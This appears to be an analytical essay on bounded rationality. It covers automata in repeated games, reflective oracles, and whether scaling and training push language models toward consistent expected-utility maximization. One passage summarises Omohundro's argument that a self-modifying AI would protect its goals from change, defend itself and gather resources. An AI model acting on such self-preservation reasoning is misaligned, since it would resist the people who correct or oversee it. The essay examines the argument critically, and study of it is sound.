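The proof depends heavily on the choice of goal. The score measures how much the agent gains by learning, so an agent that stops learning is bound to do worse. The theorem gives no reason to think that an agent with a different goal must keep learning forever.

For some modest goals, a small agent can behave optimally even in an infinite world. A pattern in the Game of Life that stores the right reply to every position in noughts and crosses can play perfectly without learning anything, because the game requires none of the countless behaviours the pattern can't produce. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a certain level of interactivity can also learn any behaviour with the same level or less, including behaviour that maximizes an ordinary reward. If they are right, a large enough agent can achieve any goal that requires only a limited amount of interactivity.

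Their experiment suggests that size alone may not be enough. They trained agents that observed only their own actions, which were lists of 1,000 numbers. Agents built from deep linear networks, whose layers only add and multiply by fixed weights between updates, sustained their interactivity, which increased considerably with extra layers and slightly with wider ones. Agents built from the more common nonlinear networks collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Nonlinear networks can represent more kinds of behaviour, so the way they learned probably caused the collapse.

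A perfectly fixed environment is also an idealization, because the machine is part of the world and replacing it with a better one changes the environment. The machine takes up space, draws power and gives off heat. A program that predicts electricity prices can usually ignore its own computer's power use. But if its owner replaces the computer with a data centre large enough to move the price, the market changes, and the program has to predict the effects of its own consumption.

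## When other agents gain computing power too

Upgrading one agent's computer usually changes its environment very little, but the environment can change a lot if it contains other agents that upgrade too. In a chess tournament, the opponents' programs are part of a player's environment because they help determine which position follows each move. If only one player buys a faster computer, that player's environment stays the same and the best attainable value cannot fall. If every player buys one, each faces a new environment, as the mail sorter does when its letters get harder. Unlike letters, opponents can also choose their programs in response to the player's own.

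### One player upgrades

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the same two players play 100 rounds and add up their points.

Game theorists often model limited players as *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the next action, and the opponent's action then determines the next state. For example, the strategy *tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

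Suppose the opponent always plays tit for tat. An automaton with a single state can cooperate every time and score 300. The ideal reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. This scores 302, but counting the rounds takes 100 states. An automaton with 50 states does best by defecting once around the middle, cooperating while the opponent retaliates, and defecting again in the last round. It scores 301, using the same chain of 49 cooperating states to time both defections.

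| States available | Best score against tit for tat | Shortfall from the ideal reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 300 | 2 |
| 50 to 99 | 301 | 1 |
| 100 or more | 302 | 0 |

As long as the opponent's program is fixed, the best score never falls and eventually reaches the ideal, as the argument for convergence predicts.

### Both players upgrade

If both players are limited to between 2 and 49 states and both play tit for tat, each scores 300. Neither can do better by changing only its own program, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, gives a limit of 99 states for a game of this length. That is correct if a lone defector gets 4 points, but if it gets 5, the mid-game defection becomes worthwhile and the limit drops to 49.

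Without any limit on the players, *backward induction* rules out cooperation. In round 100, the last round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so both defect. Round 99 then can't affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In every equilibrium, both players defect throughout and score 100 each.

If both players go from 49 states to no limit, their scores can therefore fall from 300 to 100, even though each becomes perfectly rational given what the other does. The limited player scored 2 points less than the ideal reply to tit for tat would have earned. The unlimited player faces an opponent who always defects, and the ideal reply is to defect as well, which earns 100 points.

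The limits make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. Two players with 49 states who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Removing the limits eliminates the better equilibria and leaves only the worst, in which both players always defect.

### How much memory cooperation can survive

Tit for tat stops being an equilibrium once automata can count far enough, but more elaborate programs can sustain cooperation between much larger automata. The game theorist Abraham Neyman announced this result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Let $T$ be the number of rounds and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the largest numbers of states the two players may use. For every positive whole number $k$, if $T$ is large enough and

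$$T^{1/k} \le \min(m_1, m_2) \le \max(m_1, m_2) \le T^k$$

then there is an equilibrium in which each player's average score per round is within $1/k$ of the cooperative score. The players may choose their automata at random. With $k = 10$ and a million rounds, for example, the automata could have anywhere from 4 to $10^{60}$ states and still average at least 2.9 points, provided that a million rounds is long enough. The theorem as stated does not specify the minimum length.

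A later survey by Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives a broader theorem. Consider a series of longer and longer games in which the smaller limit, $m_1$, also grows without bound but satisfies

$$\frac{\log m_1}{T} \to 0$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibria then come arbitrarily close to every feasible pair of average scores that gives each player at least 1 point. These pairs include 3 points each for full cooperation and 1 point each for constant defection. The larger automaton can be any size, so enlarging one player's automaton does not remove the cooperative equilibria.

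In 1994 the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published what Neyman describes as a special case. Their theorem requires the payoffs to be rational numbers. It covers scores that the players can get by repeating one pair of actions, if each player gets more than the other could limit them to. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies. Russell and Subramanian cite the work as "essentially a bounded optimality result", since it concerns the choice of whole programs, though it limits memory instead of speed.

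According to the slides by Yue and Mengrui, the proof in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* keeps players from counting to the last round by making them use their states to remember random sequences of moves. Each player first plays one such sequence as a "business card". The players then even out any difference in score that the exchange caused. After that, they alternate between long stretches of cooperation and short tests, in which each must play a sequence that combines both cards. Anyone who fails a test faces defection for the rest of the game.

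Cooperation built this way is fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that it relies on a complicated pattern of moves to use up the automaton's states, and that any noise would make the pattern collapse. A single misread move in a test would set off permanent punishment.

It also disappears if both automata are large enough. Neyman shows that for some constant $c$, if both players can use at least $e^{cT}$ states, the equilibrium scores are exactly those of the unlimited game. In the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, $2^{100} - 1$ states (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$) are enough. An automaton of that size can have a separate state for every sequence of moves the opponent might have made so far, so it can carry out any strategy.

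Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so 100 bits are enough for $2^{100}$ states. Russell and Subramanian's chess computer has about 67 million bits. A limit on states that is exponential in the number of rounds therefore amounts to about one bit of memory per round, and ordinary computers have more than that in all but extremely long games. Results that limit the length of the program are similar. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* reports a 2005 theorem by Lacote that cooperation can last in finitely repeated games if and only if one player's strategy has a description much shorter than the number of rounds.

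### An arms race that changes nothing

In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so upgrades cannot leave both players worse off. Their effects may cancel out, however. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. A player who picks heads or tails with equal probability scores 0 on average, whatever the opponent does. This average, which each player can guarantee, is the *value* of the game.

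Suppose two automata play matching pennies forever, the smaller with $n$ states and the larger with $m$. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proves that as both grow, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, even if $m$ is a polynomial in $n$ such as $n^3$. If both players go from a hundred states to a million, each can still guarantee an average payoff of only about 0.

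The smaller automaton protects itself by choosing a random sequence of $n$ moves and repeating it. To exploit this, the opponent has to remember the sequence, and an automaton needs a different state for each of the $2^n$ sequences it might have seen. For $n = 100$, that is again about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ states. Neyman states that the smaller automaton is safe in the limit if $(\log m)/n$ approaches zero, but that the larger one eventually wins almost every round if $m$ is at least $e^{Kn}$ for some constant $K$ greater than $\ln 2$.

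A perfectly rational agent facing such a sequence would memorize it during the first $n$ rounds and win every round after that, averaging 1 in the long run. The best program scores about 0, so its shortfall is about 1. A player's shortfall goes to zero if only that player upgrades, but it stays near 1 at every size if both upgrade at similar rates, even though each new automaton could decisively beat a sufficiently old one.

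Real players can be unpredictable without making every choice truly at random. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) consider a tennis player who serves to the left or right while the receiver tries to guess the direction. The server can expand a short random number into a long sequence with a *pseudorandom generator*. The sequence isn't truly random, but under standard assumptions in cryptography, a receiver with limited computing power can hardly do better than chance at guessing the next serve. A receiver with enough extra computing power might predict the serves, and the server would then need a stronger generator to be as unpredictable as before.

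### When a visible upgrade hurts its owner

Halpern and Pass study games in which each player chooses a program and is penalized for the computation its program uses. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection −3, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player −5. Rewards in round $m$ are multiplied by $\delta^m$, with $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1. Players see the opponent's last move without penalty, so tit for tat needs no memory. Counting rounds needs memory, which carries a penalty of at least $\alpha$.

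Defecting only in the last of $N$ rounds gains $2\delta^N$ against tit for tat. If $N$ is more than 2 and the charge $\alpha$ for counting rounds is at least $2\delta^N$, the gain doesn't exceed the charge, and both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium. With $\delta = 0.9$ and a charge of 0.02, this holds for games of 44 rounds or more. If better hardware cuts the charge to 0.002, the minimum rises to 66 rounds. Two players who cooperated throughout a 50-round game on their old computers would then each have a reason to defect at the end.

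*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008), an earlier version of the work, calls an equilibrium *computationally robust* if it remains an equilibrium, at least approximately, after every upgrade up to a given size. Tit for tat in the 50-round game remains an equilibrium after small reductions in the cost of memory. After a tenfold reduction, it does so only if the players ignore gains of about 0.01.

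If the penalty for using memory is lifted for only one player, that player may benefit. Halpern and Pass find an equilibrium in which the player who is still penalized plays tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. The penalized player loses a little in the last round, but would lose more by using the memory needed to count rounds.

In other games, a player who upgrades alone can end up worse off. Halpern and Pass assume that everyone knows what each program costs to run, so other players can react to an upgrade before it is used. Suppose a supplier is deciding whether to sign a contract with a buyer who could search it for a loophole. Each gets 3 from an honest deal and 1 if there is no deal. If the buyer exploits a loophole, the buyer gets 5 minus the cost of finding it, and the supplier gets 0.

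| Buyer's computer | Cost of the search | Buyer's net gain from a loophole | What the supplier does | Buyer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 1 | Signs | 3 |
| New, and the supplier knows | 1 | 4 | Refuses | 1 |
| New, but hidden | 1 | 4 | Signs | 4 |

The new computer raises the buyer's score by 1 if the supplier doesn't know about it and lowers it by 2 if the supplier does. The new computer could imitate the old one by never searching contracts, but the supplier has no reason to expect that. Like the manager who looks up the speed of each sorting machine before choosing its mail, the supplier responds to the hardware itself, so a buyer with a new computer faces a different environment. A buyer who could prove that the new computer could not search contracts would get the honest deal back.

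### Beliefs that include the other reasoner

The examples so far assume that the players know each other's programs or costs. A player who doesn't know them has to form beliefs about them, and the opponent's behaviour depends on beliefs about the player. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked when such beliefs can be consistent. They required each player to give some positive probability, however small, to what the others actually do, and called this a *grain of truth*. Without it, a player might rule out the truth at the start and never learn it.

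The difficulty is finding a set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategy in the set an opponent is using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small set that works for the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates for a fixed number of rounds, possibly none or all of them, then defects forever, and it switches to defection early if the opponent defects first. Suppose a player believes that the opponent will almost certainly cooperate for 20 rounds and then defect. The best reply is to cooperate for 19 rounds and defect from the 20th, which is also a strategy in the set.

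The set of all computer programs is much richer, but it fails the test. The best reply to beliefs spread over all programs is not computable in general, so it isn't in the set. AIXI has the same problem because the worlds it considers cannot contain another AIXI.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which provide a solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A query might be whether a given program will cooperate with a probability above ½. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher, no if it is lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly ½.

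The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to cooperate than defect, then defect if the answer is yes and cooperate if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program cooperates with probability ½, and the answers are consistent with the oracle's definition.

Wyeth and colleagues consider all the strategies that a program can carry out with such an oracle. They prove that this set contains every computable strategy and the best replies to every reasonable belief about which strategies in the set the other agents use. The oracle is not computable, but some reflective oracles are limit computable, as are the near-optimal policies for AIXI's task.

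They conclude that in a known game that repeats forever, players who start with suitable beliefs over this set and always choose the best reply come to play almost as they would in some approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, they can use *Thompson sampling*, picking a possible environment at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were the true one. They also conclude that with some limit-computable strategies of this kind, the probability that each player is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply approaches 1 over time, in any computable game and for any margin $\varepsilon$.

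So ideal reasoners can learn about each other without contradiction, and programs can approximate them. But the theorem gives no useful limit on how much computation the approximation needs. It also assumes that all players consult the same oracle. Different oracles can give different answers where the definition leaves a choice, so sharing one helps coordinate the players' expectations.

### Perfect rationality among several reasoners

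Perfect rationality is still well defined if the task environment specifies the opponents' programs, or a probability for each. A perfectly rational agent then plays the best reply to those programs. If those programs stay fixed, the argument for convergence applies as it did against tit for tat.

If all the players improve and respond to each other, the natural candidate for the endpoint is a Nash equilibrium, in which every player gives a best reply to the rest. But limited players may have no equilibrium to approach. Halpern and Pass give the example of rock-paper-scissors with a larger penalty subtracted from a player's payoff for using a program that randomizes. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed choice does at least as well as randomizing before the penalty, and its penalty is smaller, so neither player randomizes. But every fixed choice loses to another, so no two programs are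 each bounded-optimal against the other. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist if randomizing adds no penalty and the players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs, under some technical conditions.

Many games have the opposite problem of too many equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Nash equilibrium by itself doesn't explain why players should learn one equilibrium instead of another. In the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which one they learn can depend on the players' initial beliefs.

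Suppose each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, and scores are weighted averages per round. Each player believes that the other either always defects or plays *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for ever. Let $p$ be the probability each gives to grim trigger. A player who cooperates first, and continues only if the other has cooperated too, expects

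$$3p + 0.9(1 - p)$$

A player who always defects expects

$$1.4p + 1(1 - p)$$

Cooperating first is better if $p$ is above about 5.9%. If both players start with $p$ at 7%, both play grim trigger and score 3. If both start at 5%, both always defect and score 1. In each case, the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and each player's strategy is the best reply both to those beliefs and to what the other player actually does. The players who score 1 are therefore as rational as those who score 3, and a faster computer would not help them, because they made no calculation errors.

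## What the limit says about trained AI systems

A faster computer does not determine which of several equilibria a group of reasoners will reach, but the ideal is at least definite for a single agent in a fixed environment. Some researchers have used this ideal to predict how powerful AI systems will behave, reasoning that limited agents approach ideal expected-utility maximizers as computing power grows. But the argument for convergence concerns the best program for each machine, and an AI company's training procedure may not produce that program.

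### Reasoning from the ideal agent

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a well-known case for the inference in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An AI with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, for instance by trading A for B, B for C and C for A at a small loss each time. Omohundro expects a system that can modify itself to notice this and rewrite itself until it acts on a consistent utility function. It would then protect that function from changes, defend itself and gather resources, because these steps help with almost any goal. The AI looks for the better program itself, so the conclusion doesn't depend on human designers finding it, but the AI still has to search with limited computing power.

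The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a more modest reason for studying agents with unlimited computing power. Its researchers argued that people who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computation don't yet understand it. In chess, for example, Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching the whole game tree, decades before any computer played well. On this view, studying the ideal clarifies what builders are aiming at, whether or not real systems come to resemble it.

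Critics of the idealized approach would start from finite resources instead. Unlimited computation creates puzzles that no real machine faces, such as how two unlimited agents can each predict the other. A theory without resource limits also can't express some useful safety guarantees, such as that a design will become less sure of its goals as its computing power grows, and so act more cautiously until people have trained it further. Defenders answer that extra computing power cannot make a problem harder, because an agent can always leave it unused. This is the first premise of the argument for convergence, and it is true of the best program. But a larger trained model has more ways of fitting the same data, and nothing guarantees that training will leave the extra capacity unused when that would be best.

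### The program that training finds

Let $T(M)$ be the score of the program that training produces for a machine $M$. Its distance from the ideal then has two parts:

$$V(f_{\mathrm{opt}}, \mathbf{E}) - T(M) = \left[V(f_{\mathrm{opt}}, \mathbf{E}) - B(M)\right] + \left[B(M) - T(M)\right]$$

The first bracket is the shortfall, which will shrink according to the argument for convergence. The second is the difference between the best program the machine could run and the one it does run. This difference can be called the *training gap*, and none of the argument's premises concern it.

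The training gap can grow while the shortfall shrinks. If training on the three-rule machine always produced $r_2$ alone, the gap would be zero on the original machine but about 0.2 on a machine 100 times faster, where $r_3$ does much better than $r_2$.

In *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, Sanmay Das (2006) accepts bounded optimality as the right goal for designers but doubts that they can often reach it, because designing the best agent is itself an intractable problem, even though they have to solve it only once.

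Das gives the example of an agent called Mary, who sees 100 cases one at a time and predicts a 0 or a 1 for each. After each prediction she learns the right answer, and she gets a point if she was correct. Updating a full set of probabilities after each case would take too much computation. She could instead store all the cases and fit a new classifier every time, combine many decision trees, or use a rule that needs little computation and adjusts itself slightly after each case. Das argues that none of these methods is clearly best across domains, even if we specify Mary's computing limits exactly.

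The problem gets harder when an agent's actions affect what it learns. An exact solution exists for a gambler who faces several slot machines with fixed but unknown payout rates and discounts future winnings geometrically. The gambler uses each machine's own record to calculate a number called its Gittins index, then plays the machine with the highest index. Das notes that if the payout rates drift, or an adversary sets them, it becomes hard even to define the best way to play.

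Das does not prove that the design problem is intractable in general, and Russell and Subramanian's algorithm for ordering rules solves one version of it quickly, though for an unusually simple machine. For harder cases, Das proposes using the best *known* program as the standard instead, meaning the one people would choose if they had to hand over control of their own behaviour in that domain. This standard can rise without any change in hardware, whenever someone invents a better method.

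He also cautions that a general-purpose agent that has to hold conversations, order food and buy plane tickets must divide its resources among these tasks. The best program for the whole mixture may not be the best for any one of them, so a weakness at one task doesn't show that training failed.

### What learning can guarantee

Russell and Subramanian do prove that learning can come close to a bounded-optimal program in their rule-running machine. Suppose that the agent learns its rules from examples and also has to estimate how good each rule is. Each learned rule has a quality within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule of its kind, and each estimate is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the rule's true quality. If $l^*$ is the best program and $\hat l$ the learned one, then

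$$V(l^*) - V(\hat l) \le \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$$

Replacing the best rules with learned ones lowers a program's value by at most $\varepsilon$, because that value is an average of the qualities of the program's answers. Two estimation errors can add up, because the agent may underrate a good rule and overrate a worse one. For example, suppose that two rules finish before a fixed deadline, with true qualities of 0.70 and 0.67. If every estimate may be wrong by up to 0.02, the agent may rate them at 0.68 and 0.69 and run the worse one. It then loses 0.03, which is within the limit of $\varepsilon = 0.04$, twice the largest possible error.

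The agent can estimate the qualities by trying its rules on sample problems. By a standard inequality in statistics, a mail sorter with 40 networks needs about 37,000 test letters to measure each network's accuracy to within 0.01, with 95% confidence that all 40 estimates are that close. Making $\varepsilon$ small is harder, because the agent has to find rules nearly as good as any it could have learned. The theorem assumes a learning procedure that can do this.

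It also assumes that episodes keep coming from the same distribution and do not affect one another. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. This stage of training, called *pretraining*, fits the assumptions better than the model's later work does.

| What the guarantee needs | Pretraining, tested on similar text | Work as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same distribution in training and use | Roughly met | Often fails, as users bring new tasks |
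| Episodes that do not affect one another | Met, as a prediction leaves the text unchanged | Fails when a deleted file stays deleted |
| Enough samples to measure quality | Met for common kinds of text | Difficult for long or rare tasks |
| A learner that gets close to the best program | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row matters most, because nobody knows how well the best possible program of a given size would predict text. Even if training met every condition, the guarantee would limit only the training gap, not the shortfall.

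### Falling loss on a fixed test

Pretraining is the best place to look for convergence in practice, because it has a precise score and can use the same test for every model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns some probability $p$ to "chocolate". Its *loss* on that word is $-\ln p$, so a probability of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.92. Averaging the loss over every token (a word or part of a word) in a long text gives the model's *log-perplexity*. If the utility is minus the loss, the perfectly rational predictor gives each token its true probability given the preceding text. Its loss is still above zero, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

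In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 language models:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable weights in the model, $D$ is the number of tokens it trained on, and the other letters are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as it trains on more text, leaving $E$, the supposed loss of an ideal predictor. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues read the data off the original graphs, refitted the formula and got noticeably different constants.

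| | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss above $E$ for 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Growth in training computation needed to halve both terms above $E$ | 91 times | 49 times |

The correction reduced the model's apparent distance from the ideal by more than a third. Both fits imply that the loss converges to a limit, but neither shows that this limit is the ideal. A curve fitted to the best scores of the three-rule machine would level off at 0.7, even though a perfectly rational agent scores 1. Similarly, $E$ is the loss that one kind of network, trained in one way, would approach, and a better design might reach a lower loss.

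In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the log-perplexities of the company's models and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share when setting safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric mean of the probabilities these models gave to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

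Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models tested on the same code from OpenAI's own software, which the models had not trained on. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

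So models are getting closer to the ideal predictor on a fixed test, as expected from the argument for convergence. Nobody knows how close they are, because the ideal loss on this code is unknown. The loss can't keep falling at its recent pace of 0.156 a year, because it would drop from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every choice a programmer makes with certainty.

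The 2022 formula would not have predicted a speed-up, because if computation grows by a constant factor each year, each of the shrinking terms falls by a constant percentage, and so by a smaller amount each year. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that involves no new trend, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem in about March 2026. OpenAI could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computers it had not been able to exploit. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as a certainty. If it is right, much of the drop came from closing the two-year gap in pretraining.

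The graph's reliability is also disputed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can change even if the model's knowledge doesn't. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that recent models train on more code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested 19 models with downloadable weights on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and found that scores on the three correlate strongly. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's own models.

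Anthropic's loss curve gives some independent support. Kaplan (2026) published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

### Why predicting well is not pursuing a goal

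An ideal predictor is perfectly rational at prediction and need not pursue any other goal. Suppose a model trains on the games of amateur chess players, 30% of whom lose their queen in a certain position. An ideal predictor would give that blunder a probability of 30%. If it played by sampling moves from its predictions, it would lose its queen in that position 30% of the time, and further pretraining on the same games would not reduce that rate.

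Developers turn predictors into agents with a second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for results such as solving a problem or writing working code. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Techkoll adds his observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability while barely changing loss. OpenAI's history fits that pattern. Don't Worry About the Vase reads the graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable.

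Ivanov estimated how much progress happens outside pretraining by comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among models with equal loss, measured as log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models with downloadable weights. Progress at constant loss was therefore about 52% of the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result may not apply to the leading companies' models, or if developers had to stop lowering the loss.

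Loss can also fall suddenly without a matching jump in measured capability. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in the capability indexes to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, which affects test results but not loss.

Pachocki sees a closer connection, and describes most other AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. He may be right about where the abilities come from. A model that predicts well must contain a lot of knowledge about the world, and reinforcement learning can then direct that knowledge towards a goal. But the goal comes from reinforcement learning, so pretraining loss cannot show whether models are becoming expected-utility maximizers.

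### Preferences on the same questions

A more direct test is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave these in pairs to 23 language models and had them choose "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, several times, because a model's answers can vary.

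They then gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a spread $s$, chosen to fit the answers as closely as possible. The fitted probability that the model prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

If two outcomes have utilities of 1.0 and 0.4 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose the first about 80% of the time. The better the formula fits, the more the answers look like those of an agent with a single utility function.

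The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

Avoiding cycles is a weak requirement, since a program that always chose the longer description would also avoid them. The lottery tests are stricter. A maximizer of expected utility values an even chance of \$100 or nothing exactly halfway between its utilities for \$100 and for nothing, which doesn't follow from merely ranking outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to this rule, even when a model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with the possible winners of an election. In that case, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its error was about −0.68.

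Larger models also assigned utility to some situations as means to an end. In one design, one starting point led to a good outcome with a probability of 70% and another with a probability of 20%, and the larger models' utilities for the starting points reflected such differences more closely. The effect disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it seems to have depended on the models' knowledge of the world.

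Other results in the same study fit the ideal less well. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, even the largest gave the answer with the highest fitted utility only a little more than 60% of the time. Larger models also discounted future money more *hyperbolically*, as people do. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment $n$ months away by $1 + 0.5n$. It prefers \$1,000 now to \$1,400 in a month, because 1,400/1.5 is only about 933. But it prefers \$1,400 in 13 months to \$1,000 in 12. If it applies the same rule a year later, it will reverse that choice, which an agent with one stable utility function would not do. Mazeika and colleagues tested only choices between money now and money later, so they did not observe such reversals. They take the discounting as a sign that large models give real weight to the distant future.

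Scale may not have caused the growing consistency either. The 23 models differed in their data and their developers' tuning as well as in size. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities were more alike, and they suspect this is due to overlapping pretraining data. If so, the models may have learned consistent preferences by imitating what people write, rather than because inconsistency put them at a disadvantage, as it does in Omohundro's argument.

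Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models do more than parrot opinions. A simple linear formula recovered the utilities from a model's internal activity, and was more accurate for larger models. This is evidence that the activity contains information about the utilities, but it doesn't establish that the model uses that information to choose, just as an agent's knowledge of its environment doesn't prove that it plans.

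### Errors on easier and harder tasks

All 23 models answered the same questions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, also looked at what happens as tasks get longer and harder. They wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently, and they divided each model's errors accordingly:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

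If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in all 30 attempts, its error is all bias. If its answers vary, some of the error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is the fraction of the total error that comes from variance.

Their tests included science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. They ran three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family in several sizes, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. In all the tests, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

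Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The attempts that ran longer than the median were much less consistent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the experimenters instead told the models to reason for longer, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

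Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions but less systematic on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

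A rise in error-incoherence is compatible with convergence, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the total error falls. Suppose a model's squared bias and variance are both 0.1. A model 100 times larger might have a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.01. Its error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 91%, but its total error has fallen from 0.2 to 0.011. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern in an artificial experiment, in which they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the target, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance.

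Whether total error falls depends on whether the tasks stay the same. If a model has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each step, independently of the other steps, it fails on 63% of tasks with 100 steps. A better model with a 0.1% chance of such an error fails on only 10% of those tasks, but if its users give it tasks with 1,000 steps, it fails on 63% again. The argument for convergence predicts the improvement at a fixed task length. If tasks get longer as models improve, the failure rate can stay constant, as it did for the mail reader whose letters became harder at the same rate as its machine became faster.

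More computation can also reduce variance directly. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent that has already sent a payment or deleted a file can't average several attempts, though it could compare several plans before acting.

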